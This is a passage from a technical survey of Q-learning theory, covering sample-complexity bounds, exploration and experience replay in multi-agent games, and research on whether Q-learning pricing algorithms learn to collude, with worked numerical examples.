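In many zero-sum games, such as matching pennies, an agent has to randomise at equilibrium, so a method that switches between deterministic policies can't settle at the equilibrium. In *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) instead let the agents change their policies a little in every round.

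In a game without states, each agent estimates the payoff q of each of its actions. It moves its action probabilities a small step towards the softmax probabilities, which are proportional to e^(q/τ). The temperature τ sets the amount of exploration. The agents adjust their payoff estimates faster than their probabilities, so each opponent's policy changes slowly compared with an agent's estimates.

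In games with state, for a block of rounds, each agent fixes the value it assigns to arriving in each state, rather than its policy. During the block, it runs the stateless method in every state it visits. It then recomputes the values and begins a new block.

Chen and colleagues measure the sum of what each of the two agents could gain by switching alone to a best reply. The number of rounds needed to bring this sum below ξ, apart from an error caused by the temperature, grows as 1/ξ in games without states and, up to logarithms, as 1/ξ² in games with states. Games with states take longer partly because each agent keeps its own values, and during learning one agent's value for a state may not be exactly the negative of the other's.

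Raising the temperature τ makes the agent explore more but also increases the bound on the temperature error. Without states, the error is at most 2τ × ln A, where A is the number of actions. For two actions, keeping this bound below 0.1 requires a τ of about 0.07. An action whose estimate is 1 below the other's then has a target probability of about one in a million. Raising that probability to 5 per cent takes a τ of 0.34, which increases the error bound to 0.47. Actions that matter in a mixed equilibrium have nearly equal estimates, so the agent tries them often even when τ is low. With states, the error bound also contains 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 when γ = 0.9.

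The two rates hold for a fixed temperature τ. Their constants grow as τ falls, so they don't guarantee that agents can approach an exact equilibrium equally fast. In games with state, the theorem also requires that some joint policy keeps every state reachable.

*Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) proved that agents that learn only from their own payoffs can reach approximate Nash equilibria in two-agent zero-sum games and in identical-interest games with any number of agents.

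### Why old data lose value in games

A single Q-learner in a fixed environment can reuse a record of a state, action, reward and next state indefinitely, whatever policy produced it. In a game, the record also depends on what the other agents were doing at the time. Suppose an agent in a scrip system has 900 records of offering its services from when nineteen others were offering, and 100 from when only four were. Its chance of getting a job has risen from 5 to 20 per cent, but averaging all 1,000 records gives about 6.5 per cent, however often the agent replays them.

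This is why Arslan and Yüksel's agents reset their tables after each stage, and why rare exploration slows learning more in a game than in a fixed environment. An agent that needs 100 visits to a rare state-action pair has to make them only once in a fixed environment, but in a game it may have to repeat them whenever the other agents change their policies.

The problem became pressing when researchers replaced tables with neural networks, which usually learn from a large memory of past experience. *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that earlier work with independent learners had used only a short memory of recent experience, or none. It proposes two remedies. The first weights each record by how likely the other agents would be to take the same actions now, compared with when the record was made. If another agent's probability of taking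 the recorded action has fallen from 0.95 to 0.05, that change cuts the record's weight to about a nineteenth. The second adds information about the record's age to the network's input, so the network can learn different values for different periods. Both allowed independent learners to train stably from a memory, but the weights require the other agents' action probabilities, which a member of an anonymous network can't observe.

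Even when the game and the data are both fixed, data that cover an equilibrium are not enough to learn one in a zero-sum game, as Cui and Du (2022) proved in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* For a single agent, data that cover an optimal policy can be enough, because a cautious learner can avoid any action it knows nothing about.

In this example, the row player chooses between actions A and B, and the column player chooses between C and D. The entries are the row player's payoffs in two games.

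| Joint action | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0 | 0 |
| A and D | 1 | −1 |
| B and C | −1 | 1 |
| B and D | 0 | 0 |

The equilibrium is (A, C) in Game 1 and (B, D) in Game 2. If the records contain only these two joint actions, they cover the equilibrium of either game, but every recorded payoff is 0. No method can determine from them which game the players are in, and a row player who chooses A in Game 2 can lose 1.

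Cui and Du showed that the data must also cover what happens when either player alone departs from the equilibrium, and that a suitably cautious algorithm can then learn the equilibrium. The data need not cover rounds in which both players depart at once. With ten actions each and no states, the data must therefore cover only 19 of the 100 joint actions.

Two agents that play near an equilibrium and explore independently with ε = 0.05 produce the data the learner needs as they play. Each departs alone in 4.75 per cent of rounds. Both depart together in only 0.25 per cent, and the learner does not need those rounds. Records from before the agents came near the equilibrium are less useful because they mostly show departures from other policies.

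## Sharper sample bounds and the cost of low exploration, since 2018

When the other agents keep their policies fixed during a stage, a Q-learner in effect faces a single-agent problem, so single-agent bounds also determine how long the stage has to be. For the scrip agent, the covering-time bound of 2003 was more than 10¹⁹ rounds. Work since 2020 has cut this to about 200 million, leaving out constants and logarithms, and has shown that plain Q-learning can't do better in the worst case. The new bound is inversely proportional to how often the agent visits its rarest state-action pair, so rare exploration still requires long stages.

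### One trajectory under a fixed policy

The bounds concern an agent that follows a fixed exploratory policy and updates one entry per round. It has finished learning when every entry is within ξ of its correct value. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The bounds depend on the smallest visit frequency μ_min and the mixing time t_mix of the agent's path. After t_mix rounds, the probability of finding the agent in any given set of state-action pairs is within 1/4 of its long-run value, wherever the agent started.

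In the running example, suppose the agent spends equal time at each level of wealth and ε = 0.05. Then μ_min is 0.005, whereas it would be 0.05 if the agent chose its actions at random. Suppose also that γ = 0.9, ξ = 0.1 and t_mix = 100.

Qu and Wierman (2020), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, proved a bound for a learning rate of h/(t + t₀) in round t. The constant h must be at least 4/(μ_min(1 − γ)), which is 8,000 for the scrip agent, and t₀ must be at least 4h. This rate still falls roughly as 1/t, but the large h avoids the exponential learning time that Even-Dar and Mansour found for a rate of exactly 1/t. In Even-Dar and Mansour's example, which has one state, one action and γ = 0.9, setting h = 40 and t₀ = 160 brings the entry from 1 down to 0.1 in about 120 updates instead of 5 billion.

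Qu and Wierman's bound contains the factor t_mix/μ_min². They believed that t_mix was inevitable and left open whether the square was. Li, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning*, showed that the mixing time matters only for a start-up period and that μ_min need not be squared. Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, then improved the dependence on the discount factor. Their bound is of order

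1/(μ_min(1 − γ)⁴ξ²) + t_mix/(μ_min(1 − γ))

The table gives the main term of each bound for the scrip agent. The last row is for a modified algorithm.

| Result | Main term | Rounds, ε = 0.05 | Rounds, random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and Wierman, 2020 | t_mix/(μ_min²(1 − γ)⁵ξ²) | 40 trillion | 400 billion |
| Li and colleagues, 2020 | 1/(μ_min(1 − γ)⁵ξ²) | 2 billion | 200 million |
| Li and colleagues, 2021 | 1/(μ_min(1 − γ)⁴ξ²) | 200 million | 20 million |
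| Li and colleagues, 2020, with variance reduction | 1/(μ_min(1 − γ)³ξ²) | 20 million | 2 million |

In the three lower rows, exploring with ε = 0.05 instead of acting at random makes learning take ten times as long. Halving ε from there doubles the time but multiplies the 2003 bound by about 20.

This assumes that the agent's time in each state doesn't depend on ε. In the six-state chain it does, because trying the unusual action in the last state takes six exploratory moves in a row, so μ_min is ε⁶. At ε = 0.05, the main term of the 2021 bound is 64 trillion rounds, a million times the 64 million for random actions.

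The 2020 bound also has the same form as the stage length that Gao and colleagues calculated for Q-learners in games. If the fourth power also applies in their setting, the 400 million rounds in their two-state example would fall to 40 million.

### Where the factors come from

When an entry's error feeds back into its own updates, as in the one-state example, each visit removes only a fraction α(1 − γ) of that error, so removing the initial error takes on the order of 1/(α(1 − γ)) visits. The learning rate α also has to be small enough that random variation doesn't keep moving entries more than ξ from their correct values. The 2021 proof allows a rate on the order of (1 − γ)³ξ², which is 0.00001 here, so the agent needs about a million visits to each pair. It visits the rarest pair once in 200 rounds, so it needs about 200 million rounds. The 2020 proof needed a rate ten times smaller, and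 so ten times as many visits.

The start-up term t_mix/(μ_min(1 − γ)) is 200,000 rounds in this example, only a thousandth of the main term. It arises because consecutive rounds are similar. If the agent has 9 units now, it will probably still be rich in the next few rounds, so a short record can misrepresent how often each state occurs. Chen and colleagues explain the term by dividing the agent's path into windows of about t_mix/μ_min rounds, or 20,000 here. Even the rarest pair occurs about 100 times in each window, so the agent makes at least as much progress there as it would in about 100 updates of the whole table with a simulator. The start-up term covers about 1/(1 − γ) = 10 windows. It doesn't contain ξ, so requiring greater accuracy hardly lengthens the start-up period.

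A sample bound does not strictly require mixing. If an agent moves around a ring of ten states in a fixed order, its starting state always determines its later position, but it still visits every state once in ten rounds. In 2020, Li and colleagues also gave a bound for such cases that is proportional to the cover time.

The learning rate in the 2021 theorem depends on μ_min, which an agent in an unfamiliar environment doesn't know. According to Chen and colleagues, a schedule that adapts to the data removes the need to know μ_min without slowing learning.

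### What plain Q-learning cannot avoid

In their 2021 paper, Li and colleagues showed that the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ) comes from Q-learning itself and not just from the proof. They constructed an environment with four states and at most two actions per state in which Q-learning needs on the order of 1/((1 − γ)⁴ξ²) updates of the whole table, even with a simulator. Their result covers constant learning rates and rates proportional to 1/(1 + c(1 − γ)t) for some constant c.

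The difficulty comes from a state with two identical actions. Each gives a reward of 1. For γ = 0.9, the agent then stays in the state with probability 0.963 and otherwise moves to a state that never gives any reward, so both actions are worth 7.5. Their estimates differ by chance, and Q-learning always uses the larger. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the larger estimate is on average 0.056 above the mean of the two. Updating with it raises both estimates, which raises the next maximum, and so on. In this simple calculation, both estimates settle about 0.37 too high.

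With only one action per state, Q-learning has no maximum to take, and the number of samples it needs grows with the third power of 1/(1 − γ) instead of the fourth. No learning method can do better than the third power in the worst case. Methods that first estimate where each action leads can reach it, so plain Q-learning needs more samples than necessary by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

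In their 2026 monograph, Chen and colleagues report a matching lower bound for Q-learning from a single trajectory, so the main term, including its factor of 1/μ_min, is sharp up to logarithmic factors. They also note that overestimation is the more serious problem. For the same amount of data, the bound on how much an entry can be underestimated is smaller by a factor of 1/√(1 − γ), about 3.2 here.

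### What variance reduction saves

An ordinary update fluctuates mainly because the possible next states have different values. Variance-reduced Q-learning removes most of this fluctuation by working in epochs. At the start of each epoch, the agent freezes a copy of its table and uses a large batch of observations to estimate the average value of the next state according to that copy. In later updates, it replaces the value of the next state with

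estimated average of the old value + [current value of s′ − old value of s′]

Suppose the next state is equally likely to be worth 2 or 8, and the frozen copy's estimates of these values are 1.9 and 7.8. An ordinary update uses either 2 or 8. With variance reduction, the agent takes the average frozen estimate from its batch, 4.85, and adds the gap between the current value and the frozen one, which is either 0.1 or 0.2. Because these updates vary much less, the agent can use a learning rate of about 0.01 in the running example instead of 0.00001.

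For accuracies ξ up to 1, this reduces the fourth power to a third, which lowers the bound by a factor of 10 when γ = 0.9. The factor 1/μ_min remains, because the agent still has to collect observations of its rarest pair. In the table above, variance reduction at ε = 0.05 takes 20 million rounds, the same number as plain Q-learning takes with random actions.

Chen and colleagues consider it an open question whether methods that learn values directly can be optimal for every sample size while still using little memory.

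### Worst cases and typical cases

These figures are useful for comparing exploration rates, but they are poor forecasts of how long a particular agent will take. The full 2021 theorem multiplies the main term by powers of logarithms. For a 5 per cent chance of failure, these factors raise the figure from 200 million rounds to about 2 × 10¹⁶, and the theorem also contains an unspecified constant.

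The bound has to hold for every environment with a given μ_min and t_mix, including ones designed to be hard for Q-learning. If rewards and next states were deterministic, the agent could use a learning rate of 1, and 44 passes through all the pairs would be enough, as in the earlier calculation without randomness. At 586 rounds per pass, the average cover time in the running example, that is about 26,000 rounds. The lower bound proves that some environments are much harder than this, but it doesn't show how common they are.

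### When the policy changes during learning

An agent that acts at random for 20 million rounds learns relatively quickly but collects little reward in the meantime. Q-learners usually act on their latest estimates, so their visit frequencies keep changing. Qu and Wierman's general theorem already covered this case, provided that at every round each state-action pair had at least some minimum probability of being visited a fixed number of rounds later. But the theorem didn't relate that minimum to the agent's exploration.

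Nanda and Chen proved a bound that assumes only that some policy leads from any state to any other. In each round, their agent picks at random from all its actions with probability ρ. Otherwise it uses softmax probabilities with temperature τ, based on its latest table. Let λ be the least probability that it ever gives to any action, and let r be a number of steps in which some exploratory policy can connect any two states (a pause counts as a step). As ξ becomes small, the number of rounds needed for an average error of ξ then scales as

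λ^−(4r+2) / ξ²

With two actions and ρ = 0.10, λ is at least 0.05. If r = 3, the exponent is 14, so halving λ multiplies the bound by 2¹⁴ = 16,384.

This is an upper bound, and the number of samples actually needed may be much lower. Some such growth is unavoidable, since an agent may have to take several unlikely actions in a row to reach a distant state. In the six-state chain, where r = 5, halving ε under a fixed policy multiplies the main term by 2⁶ = 64. The exponent in Nanda and Chen's bound is 22 for this chain, so halving λ multiplies their bound by about 4.2 million. Most of the difference comes from the proof, where a factor of λ^r enters once through the speed at which errors shrink and three more times through the allowance for chance. Nanda and Chen leave the matching lower bound open.

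Their own simulation converged despite an enormous bound. It used a ring of 20 states with ten actions. Nine actions left the agent where it was, and the tenth moved it to the next state. Connecting all the states takes 19 moves, so the exponent is at least 78. With ρ = 0.15, λ can be as low as 0.015, which makes λ^−78 more than 10¹⁴².

The correct Q-values in the simulation were 100 for moving and 99 for staying, but the agent started with 90 and 100. So at first it moved in only about 1.5 per cent of rounds, compared with 10 per cent for an agent that always chose at random. The agent with the changing policy learned the correct table more slowly, and its results varied more from run to run.

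### Learning error and exploration error

Another theorem by Nanda and Chen concerns the policy the agent is using. It bounds the policy's shortfall, meaning the largest gap in any state-action pair between the optimal value and what the agent gets by following its current policy afterwards. The average squared shortfall is at most

[12γ²/(1 − γ)²] × average squared error of the table + 12ρ²/(1 − γ)⁴ + 3τ²(ln A)²/(1 − γ)²

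where A is the number of actions. The term with the table's error shrinks as the agent learns. The other two are the cost of continuing to explore, and they remain even if the table is perfect. Lowering ρ and τ reduces this permanent cost but makes the table's error shrink more slowly. When Nanda and Chen lowered both from 0.15 to 0.1 and then to 0.05 in the ring simulation, the agent's policy improved more slowly but ended up closer to the optimum.

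The bound on the reward lost to exploring is also loose. For γ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.10, the term with ρ is 1,200, which allows a shortfall of about 35, although no shortfall can exceed 20 when rewards lie between −1 and 1. The term falls below 1 only when ρ is less than 0.003. But suppose the unusual action is worth 0.1 less than the usual one in every state, as offering was in the first worked update. An agent with a perfect table that takes the unusual action in 5 per cent of rounds then loses only 0.05 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.05 in discounted reward.

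### Optimism in place of random exploration

Delayed Q-learning showed that an agent can earn nearly the optimal reward without accurately estimating the value of every bad action. Qu and Wierman point out that research on regret aims for high reward rather than accurate estimates. It must solve the problem of exploration, whereas bounds with μ_min assume that the agent visits every state-action pair often enough.

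Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, bounded the regret of a Q-learner that never explores at random. It plays episodes of H rounds with rewards between 0 and 1, and it keeps a separate table for each round of the episode. It always takes the action with the largest entry. After its t-th visit to a pair in that round of the episode, it sets

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + V(s′) + c√(H³ι/t)]

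Again, r is the reward, V(s′) is the largest entry for the next state, capped at H, c is a constant and ι is a logarithmic factor. The square root is a bonus, as in V-learning. When H = 10, the bonus without c and ι is 3.2 after 100 visits and 0.32 after 10,000.

The learning rate α is (H + 1)/(H + t). At the first visit it is 1, so the agent discards its initial entry, and from then on the bonus keeps the entry optimistic. With H = 10, the rate at the hundredth visit is 0.1, ten times that of a plain average. Jin and colleagues found this extra weight on recent results essential, because a rate of 1/t would again make learning time exponential.

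With high probability, the total regret after T rounds is at most on the order of √(H⁴SAT), where S is the number of states. For ten states, two actions and H = 10, this bound limits the average loss per episode to 1, out of a possible 10, after about 20 million rounds. A more refined bonus, based on how much the observed next values vary, reduces the main term to √(H³SAT). With that term alone, 2 million rounds would be enough, but the refined bound has another term that doesn't grow with T and keeps the guaranteed loss above 1 for about 28 million rounds. The refinement therefore helps only when the agent needs an average loss below 1.

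No method can guarantee a regret below the order of √(H²SAT), which corresponds to 200,000 rounds in this example. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* reports that a later method, UCB-Advantage, reaches this limit up to logarithmic factors.

By contrast, Q-learning with random exploration and initial entries of 0 can have regret on the order of the smaller of T and A^(H/2). With ten actions and 20 rounds per episode, A^(H/2) is ten billion. The agent may therefore lose reward for billions of rounds without the rate of loss falling, for the same reason as in the combination lock.

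Optimistic Q-learning, like the earlier optimistic methods, adapts poorly when other agents change their policies, because the exploration bonus for a state-action pair falls to a hundredth of its initial size after 10,000 visits.

### When random exploration is enough

Practitioners often choose random exploration despite its bad worst case because it is simple and works well in many tasks. Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, gave the first regret and sample bounds that account for this. They introduced the myopic exploration gap, which depends on the environment, the exploration policy and the set of value functions the agent can represent. Roughly, the gap is large if ordinary exploratory moves are enough to reveal a clearly better policy than the current one. The number of samples scales with the inverse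 square of the gap.

In the six-state chain, the agent learns nothing useful from a single exploratory move, because the only reward is at the far end. If each forward move instead gave a larger reward than the one before, the agent could discover the route one step at a time. At ε = 0.05, it would try the forward move after about 20 visits to a state on average, and once it had learned that this move was better, it would usually move forward there. Changing the policy during learning helps in this case because the agent no longer needs five exploratory moves in a row to reach the end.

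### Pooling data from several learners

Several learners can also share the exploration. In federated Q-learning, which Chen and colleagues treat as an extension of the single-agent theory, each learner updates its own table and a server regularly combines the tables, so the learners don't have to exchange raw records. No single learner has to visit every state-action pair often, as long as the group does.

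Suppose one learner usually offers its services at every level of wealth and another usually doesn't, while both explore with ε = 0.05 and spend equal time at each level. Each learner has ten state-action pairs that it visits in only 0.5 per cent of rounds apiece. The other learner visits each of those pairs in 9.5 per cent of rounds, so the average for every pair is 5 per cent, as with random actions. If the learners pool their data and the single-agent bound applies to it, each needs about 10 million rounds instead of 200 million. Pooling data from two learners with the same habits would only halve the number of rounds, to 100 million.

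The server has to combine the tables carefully. After 200 rounds, one of these learners has offered at 3 units about 19 times and the other about once. With α = 0.1 and a fixed target, their entries retain 14 and 90 per cent of the initial error. A plain average of the two retains 52 per cent, while an average weighted by number of visits retains 17 per cent.

Pooling works only if the learners have the same rewards and the same chances of moving between states. In the earlier advertising example, a table shared between a learner in the busy network and one in the idle network would be wrong for both. Even members of the same scrip system may need different tables, because an agent's best threshold depends on how often it makes requests.

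## What limited exploration does to pricing algorithms, since 2020

The sample bounds for Q-learning assume that an agent keeps exploring until its estimates are accurate. In the best-known experiments on independent Q-learners in a game with state, the agents are simulated sellers whose exploration fades much sooner. They usually end up charging well above the competitive price, and researchers disagree about why. The sellers may have learned to punish price cuts, or they may have stopped exploring before they discovered which price cuts are profitable.

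### Two sellers and 3,375 entries

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two sellers of similar products that set their prices simultaneously in every round. Each unit costs 1 to supply, and a seller that undercuts the other attracts some but not all of its customers. In the competitive outcome, where each seller's price is the best against the other's in a single round, each charges about 1.47 and earns 0.223. If they maximised their joint profit, as a monopolist would, each would charge about 1.93 and earn 0.338.

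Each seller chooses among 15 evenly spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97. The state is the pair of prices from the previous round, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 states and 225 × 15 = 3,375 table entries. Because the state includes the rival's last price, a seller's policy can respond to a price cut. The discount factor γ is 0.95, and in the main experiment the learning rate is 0.15.

In round t, each seller picks at random from all 15 prices with probability

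ρ = e^(−βt)

and otherwise charges the price with the largest entry. With β = 0.000004, as in the main experiment, ρ starts at 1 and falls to 0.67 after 100,000 rounds, 0.14 after 500,000 and 0.02 after a million.

Random exploration alone reaches a particular entry in a seller's Q-table only if both sellers randomly picked the right prices in the previous round and that seller randomly picks the right price now. The chance of this is ρ³/3,375 per round, which adds up to about 25 visits over all rounds. Calvano and colleagues count slightly differently and get about 20.

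Half of these visits come in the first 58,000 rounds and 95 per cent in the first 250,000. At an average visit, the rival chooses at random with probability 0.75. A seller therefore experiences unusual situations mostly while its rival is behaving quite differently from how it eventually will.

Calvano and colleagues ended a session when neither seller's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 rounds. This took from about 400,000 rounds with little exploration to several million with a lot. They measured the result by the profit gain:

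profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Profit gain is 0 for competitive profits and 1 for monopoly profits. In the main experiment it averaged 0.85 over 1,000 sessions, which corresponds to a profit of about 0.32 per seller per round. It lay between 0.70 and 0.90 across all the learning rates and values of β tested.

### Why the learning time matters

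With β = 0.00001 and a learning rate of 0.125, convergence took 850,000 rounds on average. If sellers changed their prices every five minutes, those rounds would take about eight years. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) points out that in a study of German petrol stations, prices changed about once an hour. At that pace, a million rounds would take 114 years.

The delay also makes it doubtful that the sellers gain by their own standard, discounted profit. In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) calculated that with γ = 0.95, everything after round 165 adds less than 0.1 per cent to a seller's discounted total. Even with the fastest-fading exploration that Calvano and colleagues tried, a seller prices at random in more than 164 of those 165 rounds. Two sellers that price at random earn 0.280 each, a profit gain of 0.50, because most of the available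 prices are above the competitive one. If prices were spread evenly around the competitive one, random pricing would earn each seller 0.172, about 23 per cent less than competitive pricing.

Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that the time scale is an open problem. Firms might train their algorithms in simulations first, but what a seller learns with one partner helps little at first with another. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained sellers with new partners and switched exploration off, the profit gain dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

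### Evidence that sellers learn to punish

The main evidence for punishment comes from a test on trained sellers. Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to cut its price for a single round, to the price that maximised its profit in that round, and then let both sellers follow their learned policies. The rival cut its price in response, and prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. On average, the price cuts tested reduced the seller's discounted profit by 3 to 4 per cent.

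When one seller was forced to cut its price slightly, both sellers then charged even less than that reduced price. Calvano and colleagues argue that this makes sense as punishment but would be odd if prices were simply drifting back to their earlier level.

They also tested sellers for which punishment could not work. Sellers with no memory of past prices cannot respond to a price cut, and their profit gains were modest. Retaliation does little to deter sellers that heavily discount future profits, and with γ = 0.35 the gain was only 0.16. If poor learning in general caused high prices, these sellers should have charged them too. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) likewise found collusion more likely when algorithms could detect and react to a competitor's current price.

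More exploration also made the sellers' behaviour more consistent with equilibrium. With about 20 random visits per entry, each seller's policy was a best reply to the other's in about half of the sessions, in the states that occurred; with about four visits, this was much rarer. Three sellers had a profit gain of 0.64 with the original β, but their tables had about 50,000 entries each, and random exploration reached each entry only about once. When Calvano and colleagues let them explore more and lowered the learning rate, the gain rose to nearly 0.75. The gain should have fallen if high prices were only a result of too little exploration.

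The slow pace may be due to Q-learning rather than to collusion. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* used soft actor-critic algorithms, a more advanced method, in the same simulated market. In some runs, the sellers learned collusive prices that were best replies to each other, much faster than Q-learners did.

### Evidence that exploration ends too soon

Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, simulated agents that buy and sell a storable good, and applied the model to battery operators. The agents quickly made decisions that looked collusive, which Abada and Lambin argued could be due to imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated strategy. Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024), in *Collusion by mistake*, supported this with a simplified model of two Q-learners in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents have no memory, so they cannot punish each other. They can still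 become trapped in cooperation if exploration fades too quickly, but they do not end up cooperating if they explore at a constant rate forever.

The payoffs from the Kant-Q example can reproduce the trap. Two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5. Suppose both agents count only the current reward and have come to cooperate. Each has a Q-value of 3 for cooperating and still has the Q-value of 1 for defecting that it learned when both were defecting. With a learning rate of 0.1, an agent that defects alone once raises its Q-value for defecting from 1 to 1.4. It takes seven such trials for that value to exceed the 3 for cooperating.

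If the agent explores with a constant ε = 0.05, and we ignore its partner's exploration, seven trials take 140 rounds on average. But if ε starts at 0.05 and shrinks by 1 per cent per round, the agent can expect only about five more trials in total. It will probably keep cooperating because it has stopped collecting evidence against cooperation.

Abada and colleagues also simulated Q-learners that could remember the previous round, in a market where firms choose quantities. They let the probability of a random choice fall to 0.1, 1 or 10 per cent by the end of learning. The agents cooperated less when they explored more.

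Den Boer and colleagues reduced the pricing game to two prices, the competitive one and the monopoly one. A seller earns 0.338 if both charge the high price, 0.223 if both charge the low one, 0.368 if it undercuts the other, and 0.118 if the other undercuts it. With only 256 possible pairs of policies, they could find every equilibrium. There are at most three:

| Policy used by both sellers | When a seller charges the high price | Exists when γ = 0.95 and |
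|---|---|---|
| Always low | Never | ρ has any value |
| Grim trigger | Only if both charged it in the last round | ρ is below about 0.52 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | If both charged the same price in the last round | ρ is below about 0.29 |

Under both policies that punish price cuts, a seller responds to a cut by charging the low price. Under win-stay, lose-shift, both sellers charge the low price for one round and then return to the high one, while under grim trigger they never return to it.

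These two equilibria don't exist while the sellers explore a lot, because a rival that often prices at random undercuts too often for cooperation to be worthwhile. The sellers can therefore learn to collude only after exploration has faded, when they have few trials left. In 1,000 runs with β = 0.0001, about 43 per cent ended in one of the two punishing equilibria and 4 per cent in always charging the low price. The other 53 per cent ended in policies that were not an equilibrium. Yet both sellers charged the high price in about 75 per cent of rounds, so many of the high prices occurred without a punishing equilibrium to sustain them.

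Den Boer and colleagues also showed that forcing a price cut can give a misleading result. In their example, when the first seller cuts its price, the second punishes it for one round, and then both return to the high price. The cut is therefore unprofitable, and prices follow the pattern that Calvano and colleagues observed. But the first seller keeps charging the high price when the second undercuts it, so the second could undercut in every round and earn 0.368 instead of 0.338. Forcing a cut on the second seller as well would reveal the problem in this example, but with 15 prices there are far too many possible plans to test them all.

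The 2026 version of *Artificial Collusion* concludes that Q-learning can find collusive equilibria only on time scales irrelevant to the firms' objective. It also notes that both firms must use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same time, which suggests an explicit cartel agreement.

### Updating the prices a seller did not charge

If untested Q-table entries keep prices high, a seller that updates those entries without charging the corresponding prices should compete harder. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes tested this idea in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) by simulating Q-learners without states. They traced collusive behaviour to the rule that an agent updates only the action it has taken.

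The alternative, synchronous updating, uses the rival's actual price to calculate what every other price would have earned. Suppose both sellers in the two-price game charge the high price and earn 0.338. A synchronous learner also records the 0.368 it would have earned by undercutting, without needing an exploratory move. With 15 prices, it updates 15 entries per round instead of one. For sellers that maximize only current profit, this brought prices down to the competitive level. The method requires information about how customers would have responded to prices the seller did not charge, which an ordinary Q-learner lacks.

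Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the sellers in those simulations had explored mechanically rather than at random. Mechanical exploration relies on optimistic starting values, as in Koenig and Simmons's work. Calvano and colleagues maintain that sellers that explore at random learn genuine collusion, even if they update only their value estimate for the price they charged.

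The threat of punishment can't affect sellers that ignore the future, so their high prices must have another cause. This doesn't settle why patient sellers with a memory charge high prices, but the way they explore also affects the result. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues gave such sellers high starting values and no random exploration, and the sellers colluded almost perfectly.

### A proof that Q-learners can reach cooperation

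Bertrand, Duque and colleagues proved in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023; conference version 2025) that two Q-learners can move from constant defection to win-stay, lose-shift. The agents share a single Q-table and remember the last round.

Win-stay, lose-shift must first be an equilibrium. An agent that defects once gains at first but loses in the next round, when both defect. The loss outweighs the gain only if

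γ > (reward for defecting alone − reward for joint cooperation) / (reward for joint cooperation − reward for joint defection)

With den Boer and colleagues' payoffs, the right-hand side is about 0.27, so γ = 0.95 is enough. With the Kant-Q payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the right-hand side is 1, so no discount factor is high enough.

The starting values must also be optimistic, within limits. In the two-price game with γ = 0.95, charging the low price forever is worth 4.46, and charging the high price forever is worth 6.75. The high price's starting value must be between 4.46 and 5.57 in the state that follows a round of low prices, and between 5.57 and 6.75 in the state that follows a round of high prices. For example, these values could be 5 and 6, with the low price's starting values somewhat higher so that both agents begin by charging the low price.

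As the agents keep charging the low price, its entry falls towards 4.46. When it drops below 5, both switch to the high price. They return to the low price in the next round because it still has the larger entry after a round of high prices. The agents now alternate between the two prices, and this second entry falls as well. When it drops below 6, both start charging the high price every round. The entry for doing so then rises towards its correct value of 6.75, so they don't switch back.

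This first version of the proof needs no random exploration. The agents share a table, so they always switch in the same round, and neither learns what it would gain by undercutting the other. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes a similar result by Karsten Hansen and colleagues, in which two identical deterministic algorithms never observe the benefit of undercutting because they always experiment in the same way.

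Bertrand and colleagues then allowed each agent to depart from its usual action with a constant probability ε. If ε and the learning rate are small enough, the agents still reach win-stay, lose-shift or the alternating policy with high probability. In simulations with γ = 0.6, smaller values of ε and the learning rate made cooperation more likely, and with ε = 0.2 the agents never cooperated. The proof depends on the agents sharing a table. Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations in which agents with separate tables still cooperate most of the time, but switch among several policies.

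Xu and Zhao (2024) reached a different conclusion for agents without memory. They proved that in a class of symmetric games that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma and price competition, only strict Nash equilibria, where any change of action makes an agent worse off, are stable in the long run when random shocks continue. They therefore attribute collusion to insufficient learning. The two results are compatible because agents with memory can reach and keep a cooperative equilibrium, while cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma without memory is always a mistake, even if it lasts a long time.

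### Profitable plans the sellers never tried

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (October 2026), Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested the original 15-price game more thoroughly. They trained 1,024 pairs of sellers for two million rounds each, then froze their Q-tables. The sellers charged about 1.78 on average, two-thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The forced one-round price cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs, much as in 2020.

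When a rival's strategy is held fixed, the game becomes a Markov decision process with 225 states, so Lopes de Moraes and De Losso could calculate the best reply exactly. This reply raised a seller's discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were already using a best reply, and both sellers were doing so in only one pair.

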